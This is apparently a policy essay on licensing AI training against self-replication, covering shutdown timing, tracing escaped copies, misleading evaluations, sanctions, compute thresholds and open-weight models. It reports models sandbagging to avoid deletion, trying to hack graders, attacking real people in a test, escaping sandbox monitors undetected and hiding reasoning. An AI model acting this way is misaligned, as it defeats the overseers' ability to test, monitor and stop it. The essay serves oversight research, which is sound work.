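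A company probably has to stop an agent before its first copy starts running, because the company's own switch will not reach the copy. If the agents in July had been doubling every 54 minutes, with every attempt succeeding, a single agent would have become about 70 in the five and a half hours after the alert. A license could reasonably allow 15 minutes from the shutdown order until the last instance stops, which would leave 39 of the 54 minutes to detect the escape and decide what to do.

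Once there are copies outside, defenders can shrink their number only by removing more than a share p / (1 + p) of them in each period, where p is the replication success rate. At a success rate of 6%, they would have to remove about 6% of the copies every 54 minutes. At 33% they would have to remove about a quarter, and at 100% more than half.

### Copies on other people's machines

Nobody has shown that defenders could work at that speed. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for responding to a loss of control and writes that very little research addresses what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), calls for comprehensive emergency protocols.

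The first task is to find the hardware running the model. A copy in a rented cloud account is the easiest case, because the provider can close the account once someone identifies it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes a harder one, in which many copies run on consumer hardware or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The machines may then belong to thousands of owners in dozens of countries, most of them unaware that anything is wrong. Network operators could block some of the traffic between copies, but a copy that loses its connection may still be running.

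Defenders could also try to stop an agent without finding its machine. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tested signals placed in web pages and other material that an agent reads. Its best method succeeded 98% of the time against an agent built on Grok 4.3 and 83% of the time against one built on GPT-5.2. The method was feasible against models with safety training, but someone who has the weights can remove that training. The method also conflicts with the defense against fake stop requests. Fable 5 ignored stop requests hidden in its data in 31 of 32 cases, and a model that does this may ignore these signals too.

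Another proposal would build the switch into the chips. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for processors that run only with a valid authorization. Officials could then disable a copy of the model by letting the authorization expire. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they need hardening against attempts to get around them and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Processors already in use would still lack the switch.

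A regulator could partly test whether escaped copies can be found by placing harmless marked agents with cloud providers that agree to take part, then recording how many the providers find and how long they take. The results would probably be too optimistic, since providers that volunteer are likely to be better prepared than the rest, and the test would not cover hijacked machines. A license can require the developer to keep emergency contacts at the large providers, have identifying information about its weights ready to send them, and join the test every year. But it cannot reasonably require the developer to guarantee that an escaped copy will be found and shut down, because the copy may be running on the servers of a company that does not know about the license.

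## Checking compliance when the tests can mislead

A regulator would learn most of what it knows about a model from tests, but a model that should fail a test can still pass it. The cause may be the testers, the company or the model itself.

### How a dangerous model can pass

Weak elicitation is probably the most common reason that tests mislead. A company that spends too little time improving its harness could report too low a figure in good faith, as UK AISI's experience with harnesses shows. A figure that was accurate at the time of the test can also become too low when someone later builds a better harness. A pass should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, and the company should have to keep the checkpoint so that inspectors can retest it.

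A model can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. A training license could create a similar motive, since a high replication score would halt the model's training. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that they may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

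Testers have often looked for signs of sandbagging in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's recent findings, describes a test in which models had to solve math problems without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could probably also decide to fail a test without leaving a written record.

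Training on a test usually raises the score, but a company could also train its model to fail or refuse replication tasks. This could happen by accident if ordinary safety training included requests that resembled a published test.

The company may also choose which checkpoint to submit. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and passes the test if it fails 20 times in a row, which gives it a 36% chance of passing. If the company privately tests five nearly identical checkpoints and submits one that passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 89%, with no change in what the model can do.

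Scores can also be too high. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. If it had reached the grader, it might have recorded a success on a task it never completed. Someone therefore has to read the successful runs too. Under a license against escape, an attempt like this one is itself worth investigating.

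### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to behave, for instance by giving it an opportunity to sabotage its work.

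A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it may behave as it would anywhere else. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and criticizes Anthropic for not measuring it. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found evidence that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the choices better or worse.

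Experiments that change what the model believes are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2, which is Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, also reported that covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it.

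Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. In July 2026 Mythos 5 attacked real people during one of UK AISI's hacking evaluations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A company therefore could not excuse an escape attempt merely by showing that the model had written "this is probably a test".

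Newer models behaved better in the same investigations, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. The models could have been trained better, or they could have recognized that they were being evaluated. Reading what a model writes may not settle which explanation is right. IAPS cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions.

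Evaluation awareness therefore makes good behavior in propensity tests even weaker evidence than it already was. A regulator should not relax a security condition because a model passed up every chance to escape from a sandbox it may have recognized as a test.

Capability tests are more reliable because if testers tell an agent to copy itself and a working copy appears, the agent can do it, whatever it believed about the test. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have failed on purpose, and the 96% figure does not measure how often that happens. Direct evidence is limited. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for a related behavior, sabotage of safety research, and confirmed no cases in the Anthropic models they tested. UK AISI cautions that the method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages its work only when confident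 of success. A license can accept a success on a capability test once someone has checked for cheating, but it should require more evidence that a failure reflects inability.

### Making a pass harder to obtain wrongly

Inspectors can prevent a company from submitting its weakest checkpoint for testing by choosing the checkpoints themselves. The company would save checkpoints on a fixed schedule and send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each one when it was saved. Inspectors would pick some at short notice and confirm that the fingerprints matched. They would also choose the tasks, the harness and the time limit. Inspectors would still miss a more capable branch of the run if the company kept it off the schedule, so they would have to compare the saved checkpoints with the computing time the run used.

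Keeping test tasks secret makes it harder for a company to train its model on them. The regulator could publish the standard and a few sample tasks, and keep the rest secret until test day. A model that fails the published tasks but succeeds on similar secret ones has probably learned to recognize the published versions, though a secret task can still look like a test to the model. A company that runs a secret task on its own machines can record it, so the regulator will have to keep paying people to write new ones. Secrecy also makes a result harder to challenge in court, so officials could show the company any task that counted against it and then retire that task.

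Inspectors with access to the training logs could check whether the company had trained on test material or rewarded the model for failing, but the volume of records would make this difficult. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. It noticed only while collecting records for METR that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, of 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Human inspectors could not read that many, so they would also have to rely on AI models, preferably from a different developer.

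The preparation for METR shows that an outsider's request for records can expose a gap before the outsider has read anything. A regulator should therefore ask for complete sets of logs, including some it has no particular reason to suspect.

Logs that omit the model's reasoning are less useful. In UK AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, the monitor saw only the agents' actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening,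 some faster than they expected.

Fine-tuning is the most direct check for sandbagging. Testers take a copy of the model and train it further on examples of the task done correctly, or reward it whenever it succeeds. If a model that never completed the replication chain succeeds after a small amount of this training, it probably had most of the ability already. Replication suits the method because a program can confirm each success. The result is harder to interpret after a lot of training because the model may have learned something new. Rewarding success has no effect on a model that never succeeds during training, so a model that sandbagged consistently might go undetected. The testers would need access to the weights and would be making a more dangerous model, so they should work inside the company's protected network and delete the copy afterward.

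Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to counter its unstated awareness of being tested. With that access, they can steer the model by adjusting its internal activity while it runs. A license could require paired tests, one with the model unaltered and one with its awareness of the test suppressed, and require the company to report the difference. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would be only mildly reassuring, because steering might not fully suppress the awareness and can also make the model worse at the task.

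People inside the company may know what the tests miss. An engineer might know that the company submitted an old harness, or that a manager delayed a test until after a deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that most of the state and foreign frontier AI laws it compared protect whistleblowers. The protection can be narrow. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* points out that California's law covers an ambiguously defined group of employees, and only risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It would be hard to show that a weak harness meets that threshold. A license should protect any employee or contractor who reports a breach of a license condition, whatever its likely consequences. Even so, fewer people will be able to notice a breach as agents take over more of the work.

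### Who should do the checking

The developer has the best access to its own model and knows it best, so it will have to run most of the routine tests, but it should not also decide what the results mean. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, without saying what result would have counted. He thinks most of these decisions turn out well, but a regulator would still have nothing to check them against.

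A private auditor can be more independent, depending on its contract. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR expects different terms in future. Under a license, the law would give the auditor access and the right to report to the regulator, and the company could redact only the public version.

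Government institutes have no commercial interest in the test results and can use classified information about attackers. UK AISI already tests models before release, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers. A licensing law would have to give some body the power to impose them. It might be wise to keep the testers separate from the officials who punish companies, since developers now cooperate with the institute voluntarily and might share less with an enforcement agency.

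Relying on one institute is also risky, so the regulator needs at least one other accredited tester. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations to improve its security and resumed most evaluation work only around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a license had required UK AISI's approval at each checkpoint, training runs across the industry could have stopped for reasons unrelated to their safety.

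*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and that government bodies verify the claims. It gives companies this role because they hold much of the expertise. The report treats California's SB 53 as the first trial of this approach and says the state still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

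Verification is the weaker part of that trial. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to reduce opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Disclosure gives inspectors a claim to test, but they also need a legal right to enter the building and run the model.

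ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would give the government that role from the start. It separates two questions: whether a company follows its own safety framework, and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private verifiers could eventually help with the first question, but only the government could answer the second. The change would happen in three phases, separately for each type of risk:

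| Phase | Who examines whether the company follows its framework |
|---|---|
| 1 | Government examiners |
| 2 | Government examiners and one accredited verifier chosen by the developer |
| 3 | Two accredited verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government |

Examinations would move to private verifiers only after an official had certified that there was enough accredited capacity, and the government would keep conducting a share of them in every phase. The regulator would pay verifiers from a fund financed by developers' fees. A verifier could earn only a limited share of its revenue from any one developer, and both verifiers and government teams would rotate. A marked difference between two examinations would trigger a review.

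These rules deal well with the auditor's financial dependence on the company. The revenue cap may be hard to apply, though, because there are so few frontier developers that a specialized verifier might have only three or four clients. ARI doubts that a healthy market exists today and designed the plan to work without one. For replication tests, two verifiers are useful only if they choose their checkpoints and harnesses separately. Otherwise, both could make the same mistake and agree.

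Two other proposals rely more on the government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would strengthen CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, as the main US institution for frontier safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place independent examiners inside the companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Resident examiners could watch the company choose a checkpoint and prepare the harness, unlike a visitor who receives a finished result. But they may grow close to the people they supervise, so ARI's rotation rule would be useful here too.

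An international body would be the most credible verifier to other governments, but it would probably have the least access. Checking national regulators would be a more realistic role for it. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would harmonize and monitor domestic regimes. Its inspectors could repeat a few of a national regulator's tests and leave day-to-day supervision to that regulator.

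### Graded sanctions

When a verifier finds a breach, the regulator needs a proportionate response. If its only sanction is revoking the license, it will rarely use it. Revocation could waste an enormous investment and remove one of only about five frontier developers. The company would sue, and politicians would ask why officials had given foreign rivals an advantage over a late report. The company can foresee this, so it has little reason to fear revocation.

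A smaller penalty can deter more if the regulator is more likely to impose it. Suppose a company saves $15 million by skimping on elicitation. If losing its license would cost $10 billion but the regulator revokes the license in only one such case in a thousand, the expected cost is $10 million, so the company still gains by skimping. A $40 million fine imposed in half of such cases has an expected cost of $20 million, which is more than the company saves.

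The sanctions could rise with the seriousness of the breach:

| Breach | Sanction | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A late or incomplete test report | Corrective order with a deadline, then daily fines | A complete report |
| Elicitation well below the required standard | A fine, and an outside team runs the tests at the company's expense | Company results that match the outside team's for a set period |
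| Missing checkpoints or logs, or refusal to admit inspectors | Suspension of the training run | The regulator confirms that it has the records and access it needs |
| A hidden result, a substituted checkpoint or training during a suspension | Loss of the license | A new application after a fixed period |

Repeated breaches at one level should lead to the next. Revocation must also include an order about the weights, because a company that can no longer train a model may still be able to run it. The regulator could require the company to lock down the weights under outside supervision until a court has heard any appeal.

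A failed replication test does not belong in this table, since the company has broken no rule by training a capable model. Training may have to pause, but the regulator should treat the pause as a precaution and add no fine. If reporting a bad result hurt the company more than hiding it, the license would encourage concealment. ARI applies the same principle to its disclosure rules on automated AI research. It would never penalize a company solely for a truthful disclosure, and it would protect companies that correct their own filing errors in good faith.

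ARI would also let senior officials halt development in an emergency. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This limits official discretion but works poorly against sandbagging, because a regulator who suspects that a model failed on purpose may have no evidence of imminent harm. ARI partly addresses this by requiring companies to write the conditions for stopping into their safety frameworks, and by halting further development while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. A license could go further and suspend a run whenever the company could not show that a test was sound, leaving the emergency power for dangers that nobody had anticipated.

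### What a state could show other states

A government that enforces its license well may still have to convince other states that it does. A neighboring state cares whether an agent could escape and reach its networks, but it has no right to see a company's training methods. A full record of a successful replication test would also be dangerous to share, because it would describe how to carry out the attack.

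A government could publish much of the useful information without revealing secrets, including its license conditions, the number of runs it had licensed, the dates of its inspections and the sanctions it had imposed. This would show that a system existed and that officials used it, but not that the inspections were any good.

To support a particular result, the government could give other states a digital fingerprint of the test record on the day of the test, which would not reveal the record's contents. If a dispute arose later, agreed inspectors could examine the record in a secure room and use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered it. This check would not detect a record that was false from the beginning.

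A joint test would provide stronger evidence. Inspectors from both states would agree on the harness and check the equipment, then run the model on an isolated machine inside the host's data center. Only an agreed result would leave the room, such as whether the model had produced a working copy of itself in a set number of runs. The host would keep the weights, and the machine would erase its records afterward. The visitors would also need proof that the model was the one in training and not a weaker substitute. They could match its fingerprint to one the host had committed to earlier and to the training run's computing records. Evaluation awareness would remain a problem, so a joint test is better suited to checking capability than intentions.

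Arms control offers some experience with such arrangements. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research center in Sweden, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and concluded that an AI treaty would probably need a hybrid of existing models. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Frontier training happens at far fewer sites, but the inspectors would need skills that few people outside AI companies have. Some details could be settled outside the treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that each country agreed the specifics of its nuclear inspections with the IAEA separately, so a state could negotiate protection for particular secrets.

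Some doubt about compliance will remain whatever the states agree. War on the Rocks describes the Cold War negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have reduced the doubt but also created opportunities for spying. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many to allow, and the treaty they signed did not ban underground tests. The number each side proposed was a political judgment about how much uncertainty it could accept. Governments would have to make the same judgment about replication, because a joint test can show that a model failed to copy itself under agreed conditions but cannot rule out that it would succeed under others.

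## Models a training license would miss

License conditions bind only the companies that need a license. Most proposals base that requirement on the number of operations used to train a model, which is a poor guide to whether the model could spread.

### How a compute trigger works

A company can estimate the count before it starts training. For a language model, a standard approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

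where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters the model uses to process each token, and D the number of tokens in the training data. The company needs a license if C exceeds the legal threshold. Several proposals set this at 10<sup>26</sup>, while the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would start at 10<sup>25</sup>.

A compute trigger is practical because it applies before a model exists to test, and inspectors can check the operation count against the processors' records. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common data-center processor, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so the run would occupy nearly 100,000 of them for a month.

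Models trained with much less computing power can already replicate. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). If Z.ai trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is plausible, training took about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is below both thresholds, although later reinforcement learning would add to it. On the same assumption, training took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse.

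Larger training runs also tend to produce larger models, which fewer machines can run. The table assumes 8 bits per parameter. Its last row is based on Nolan (2026), *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, which puts some frontier models at more than 5 trillion parameters.

| Model | Size of the weights | 80-gigabyte processors needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
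| Gemma 4, 26-billion version | 26 gigabytes | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 gigabytes | 10 |
| A 5-trillion-parameter model | 5 terabytes | 63 |

More training makes a model better at each step of the replication chain but can leave fewer machines able to run it. A small model that is just capable enough to replicate may therefore spread further than a much more capable one.

A model can also improve without another large training run. GLM-5.2 is the same size as its predecessor, GLM-5.1, but Artificial Analysis measured a gain of 16 percentage points, to 78%, on a test of command-line work. Notes can help even without further training. In experiments that Nolan describes, small models left notes for later copies of themselves, and their success rate at setting up a working model rose from 45% to as much as 84%. A law could count all the training a model has received, including fine-tuning, but not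 the effect of a harness that someone writes next year.

One remedy is to require developers to notify the regulator of any training run above a lower compute threshold, for example 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and to screen the finished model with an inexpensive test such as the Fudan copying task. They would need a license only if the model passed. A run of that size would cost about $1.4 million at $2 per processor-hour, so the rule would cover start-ups as well as the largest laboratories. It would also be harder to enforce, because fewer than 1,000 processors could finish the run in a month. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold as small models improved. The lower threshold is a reasonable basis for notification and testing, but requiring a full license for every developer of that size would cost far more and still miss people who fine-tune downloaded models.

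### Anthropic's study of household devices

On October 12, 2026, Zhou and Freeman, researchers at Anthropic, published a study of whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to complete the whole sequence. A 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested, working out unfamiliar devices in a way that ordinary malware cannot.

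The researchers also ran the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, writing a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes.

GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the full copying cycle. It reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials, a success rate with a 95% Wilson interval of about 38% to 96%. Zhou and Freeman report that stronger models could also complete the cycle, and these must have been closed models.

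The tests were much easier than a real attack. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, so the researchers treat the success rate as an upper bound. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. At 8 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2's weights alone would fill the memory of 186 of the TV boxes. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, so the experiment did not meet Pan and colleagues' standard for self-replication.

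Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents and that the agents had instructions to spread, and he called the experiment "engineered to succeed". This is a good objection to any claim that household devices are already at risk, but it does less to weaken the narrower finding that GLM-5.2 can string together steps that smaller models can only do separately. Anthropic also competes with free open-weight models, which is one more reason for an outside group to repeat the work.

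The prediction that small models may be "months away" from replicating on such devices assumes that they keep improving at their historical rate. If they do, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which The Dispute Index notes they call a rough estimate. Zhou and Freeman add that small replicators may be possible soon afterward. That second prediction is less certain, because GLM-5.2 did not run on the devices or have to get past a login.

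Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month, and defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the copies each day to stop the growth. The replicator would spread far more slowly than those in the Palisade experiments could, but hardly anyone monitors a TV box for intrusions, and it would have no cloud account for a provider to close.

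### Open-weight models already released

A regulator cannot recall a model once people around the world have downloaded its weights. Weight security and a developer's off switch are then useless for controlling the model, and a capability threshold takes effect too late.

Replication tests are still useful because a regulator can test a public model without anyone's permission. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that one AI worm's full attack succeeds about 37% of the time and suggests using the attack to test future open-weight models. The results would show cloud providers what to prepare for and give the regulator a baseline for deciding which checkpoints need strict security.

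Websites that host model weights could watch for suspicious downloads, but in most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent took the weights from its own machine.

For future models, a license could require separate approval before a company publishes any weights. Testers should use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The approval requirement should cover all of the company's models, not only those from its largest training runs. Google, for example, would presumably need a license for its most capable models, and the requirement would then also cover Gemma 4. A company that trains only small models would not need a license, so the requirement would not apply to it unless the law also regulated publication directly.

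If the pass mark allows any release that adds little to the risk from models already available, the rule also needs a fixed ceiling, such as refusing to approve any model that completes the chain against defended servers. Without one, if each new model were allowed to succeed 5 percentage points more often than the best public one, ten releases could raise the success rate from 33% to 83%.

A release condition would hurt outside researchers, who study open weights in ways that an API does not allow, and small companies that build products on them. American courts would also probably examine a ban on publication more strictly than a rule about training. The condition is easiest to justify for the few models above the ceiling, because published weights cannot be recalled.

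### Developers in countries without licensing

GLM-5.2 also shows the limits of national control. Z.ai released it to subscribers on June 13, 2026. Lambert (2026) writes in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that the AI world was then still reeling from the American restrictions on Claude Fable 5. Those restrictions immediately affected an American company, but American officials had no comparable control over Z.ai.

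A domestic license cannot make a foreign developer test its checkpoints, stop training at a threshold or monitor its sandboxes. Weight security still helps because it makes it harder for such a developer to steal a stronger model. Emergency shutdown arrangements with cloud providers also help, since providers can close an account wherever the model was developed.

A government can also regulate the parts of a foreign developer's business that fall within its jurisdiction. It could require a license for any large training run in data centers in its territory, including runs by foreign customers, and make developers have their models tested before selling access to them. The testing rule would not affect a company that gives its model weights away.

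Matching rules among countries would close more of the gap. They matter most for the release of open weights, because one country that allows publication can undo every other country's refusal. Weight security, by contrast, protects the models in one country even if no other country adopts it.

A common rule on release would also be relatively easy to verify, because anyone can test a model on a public website, whereas a government can hide a training run, especially a small one. Anonymous leaks would be an exception. States could therefore agree on a replication test and a ceiling for public models before settling how to inspect one another's laboratories.

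China has some reason to take part, since its networks would be exposed to a worm, and Chinese researchers have developed several of the replication tests. But Chinese developers also benefit from releasing weights. Lambert writes that they have taken every easy opportunity to market themselves as defenders of open models. American restrictions on American companies make this marketing easier. A government that wants others to adopt its release rule should therefore expect to offer something in return, perhaps shared test results or access to defensive tools.

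### People who set a model to spread

A model with no tendency to replicate can still become a worm if a person tells it to spread. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts saw the Palisade experiment more as a sign of how hacking tools are evolving than as AI escaping human control. The article also cites researchers who argue that self-copying alone does not make a system dangerous without other things, such as objectives and access to tools. A person who releases a worm can give it both an objective and the tools to pursue it.

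The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* devises a separate attack for each target, so patching is a weaker defense against it. Earlier worms, such as WannaCry, relied on vulnerabilities chosen in advance, and defenders could stop the spread by fixing them. The adaptive worm also runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over, so its operator does not need an account that a developer could close.

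Propensity tests are little help in assessing this danger, because the instruction comes from outside the model. Capability tests that leave out refusals are much more relevant. Weight security also helps by keeping the strongest models away from criminals. If an attacker uses a licensed model through an API, the developer can watch for attempts to build a worm and suspend the account. A license could require this monitoring.

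The developer would have to act before the first copy was running, because blocking the account would not stop copies of an unlicensed model, such as the Qwen copies that Claude Opus 4.6 installed in the Palisade experiments.

Identity checks by cloud providers would target another step, renting machines. This is a sensible place for a barrier because the models UK AISI tested in 2025 navigated providers' websites well but could not pass the simulated identity check.

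A check is less of an obstacle to a person, who can use their own documents or someone else's. But it leaves a record for investigators, which may deter some people, and it gives the provider someone to contact when an account starts behaving like a worm. Providers could repeat the check when a customer suddenly rents many more processors, and require resellers of their capacity to do the same.

To cover small models, identity checks would have to apply to very small rentals of computing power. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one processor, so a rule that covered only customers able to train a frontier model would miss it. Checking everyone who rents a single processor would burden students and small businesses and require providers to store a lot of sensitive data. Providers could limit that burden by accepting an identity that a bank or government service had already verified.

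Checks in one country would also send some customers to providers elsewhere. The Palisade chain ran on machines from three providers on three continents. Rental checks also don't cover hijacked servers or household devices. They work best against agents and people who pay for their machines. Cloud checks therefore need their own law, separate from the training license.

### Cost without containment

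These gaps support the broader objection that licensing would burden a few companies with tests, security requirements and delays while anyone could download a model that completes the replication chain. On this view, customers might move to foreign models, and the number of systems able to spread would hardly change. The objection has become stronger as open-weight models have improved. Artificial Analysis found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work.

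The best answer is that the strongest models are still the most dangerous to lose control of. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from release in April 2026, could find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in networks that people believed were highly secure. An escaped copy of such a model might get through defenses that would stop GLM-5.2.

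If the strongest model escaped, defenders would also lose their main advantage. Import AI describes a scenario in which people release defensive agents that act like white blood cells against hostile ones. These agents are more likely to succeed if they run on more capable models than the hostile ones do, but defenders might have nothing stronger than an escaped frontier model.

The strongest models are harder to run elsewhere, which limits this danger somewhat. Each copy of a 5-trillion-parameter model needs dozens of data-center processors, so the model could not spread through ordinary computers, and its copies would be easier to find. But a foreign state that stole the weights would have the hardware, and an escaped model could direct smaller models on other machines.

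A license therefore mostly provides time before open-weight developers reach the same level of ability. Defenders can use that time to fix the vulnerabilities that the strongest models find. This benefit makes weight security and containment worth paying for even if no other country adopts them. It is a weaker argument for stopping training at a low threshold, because a long national pause would let foreign open-weight models catch up, and defenders would lose the lead they depend on.
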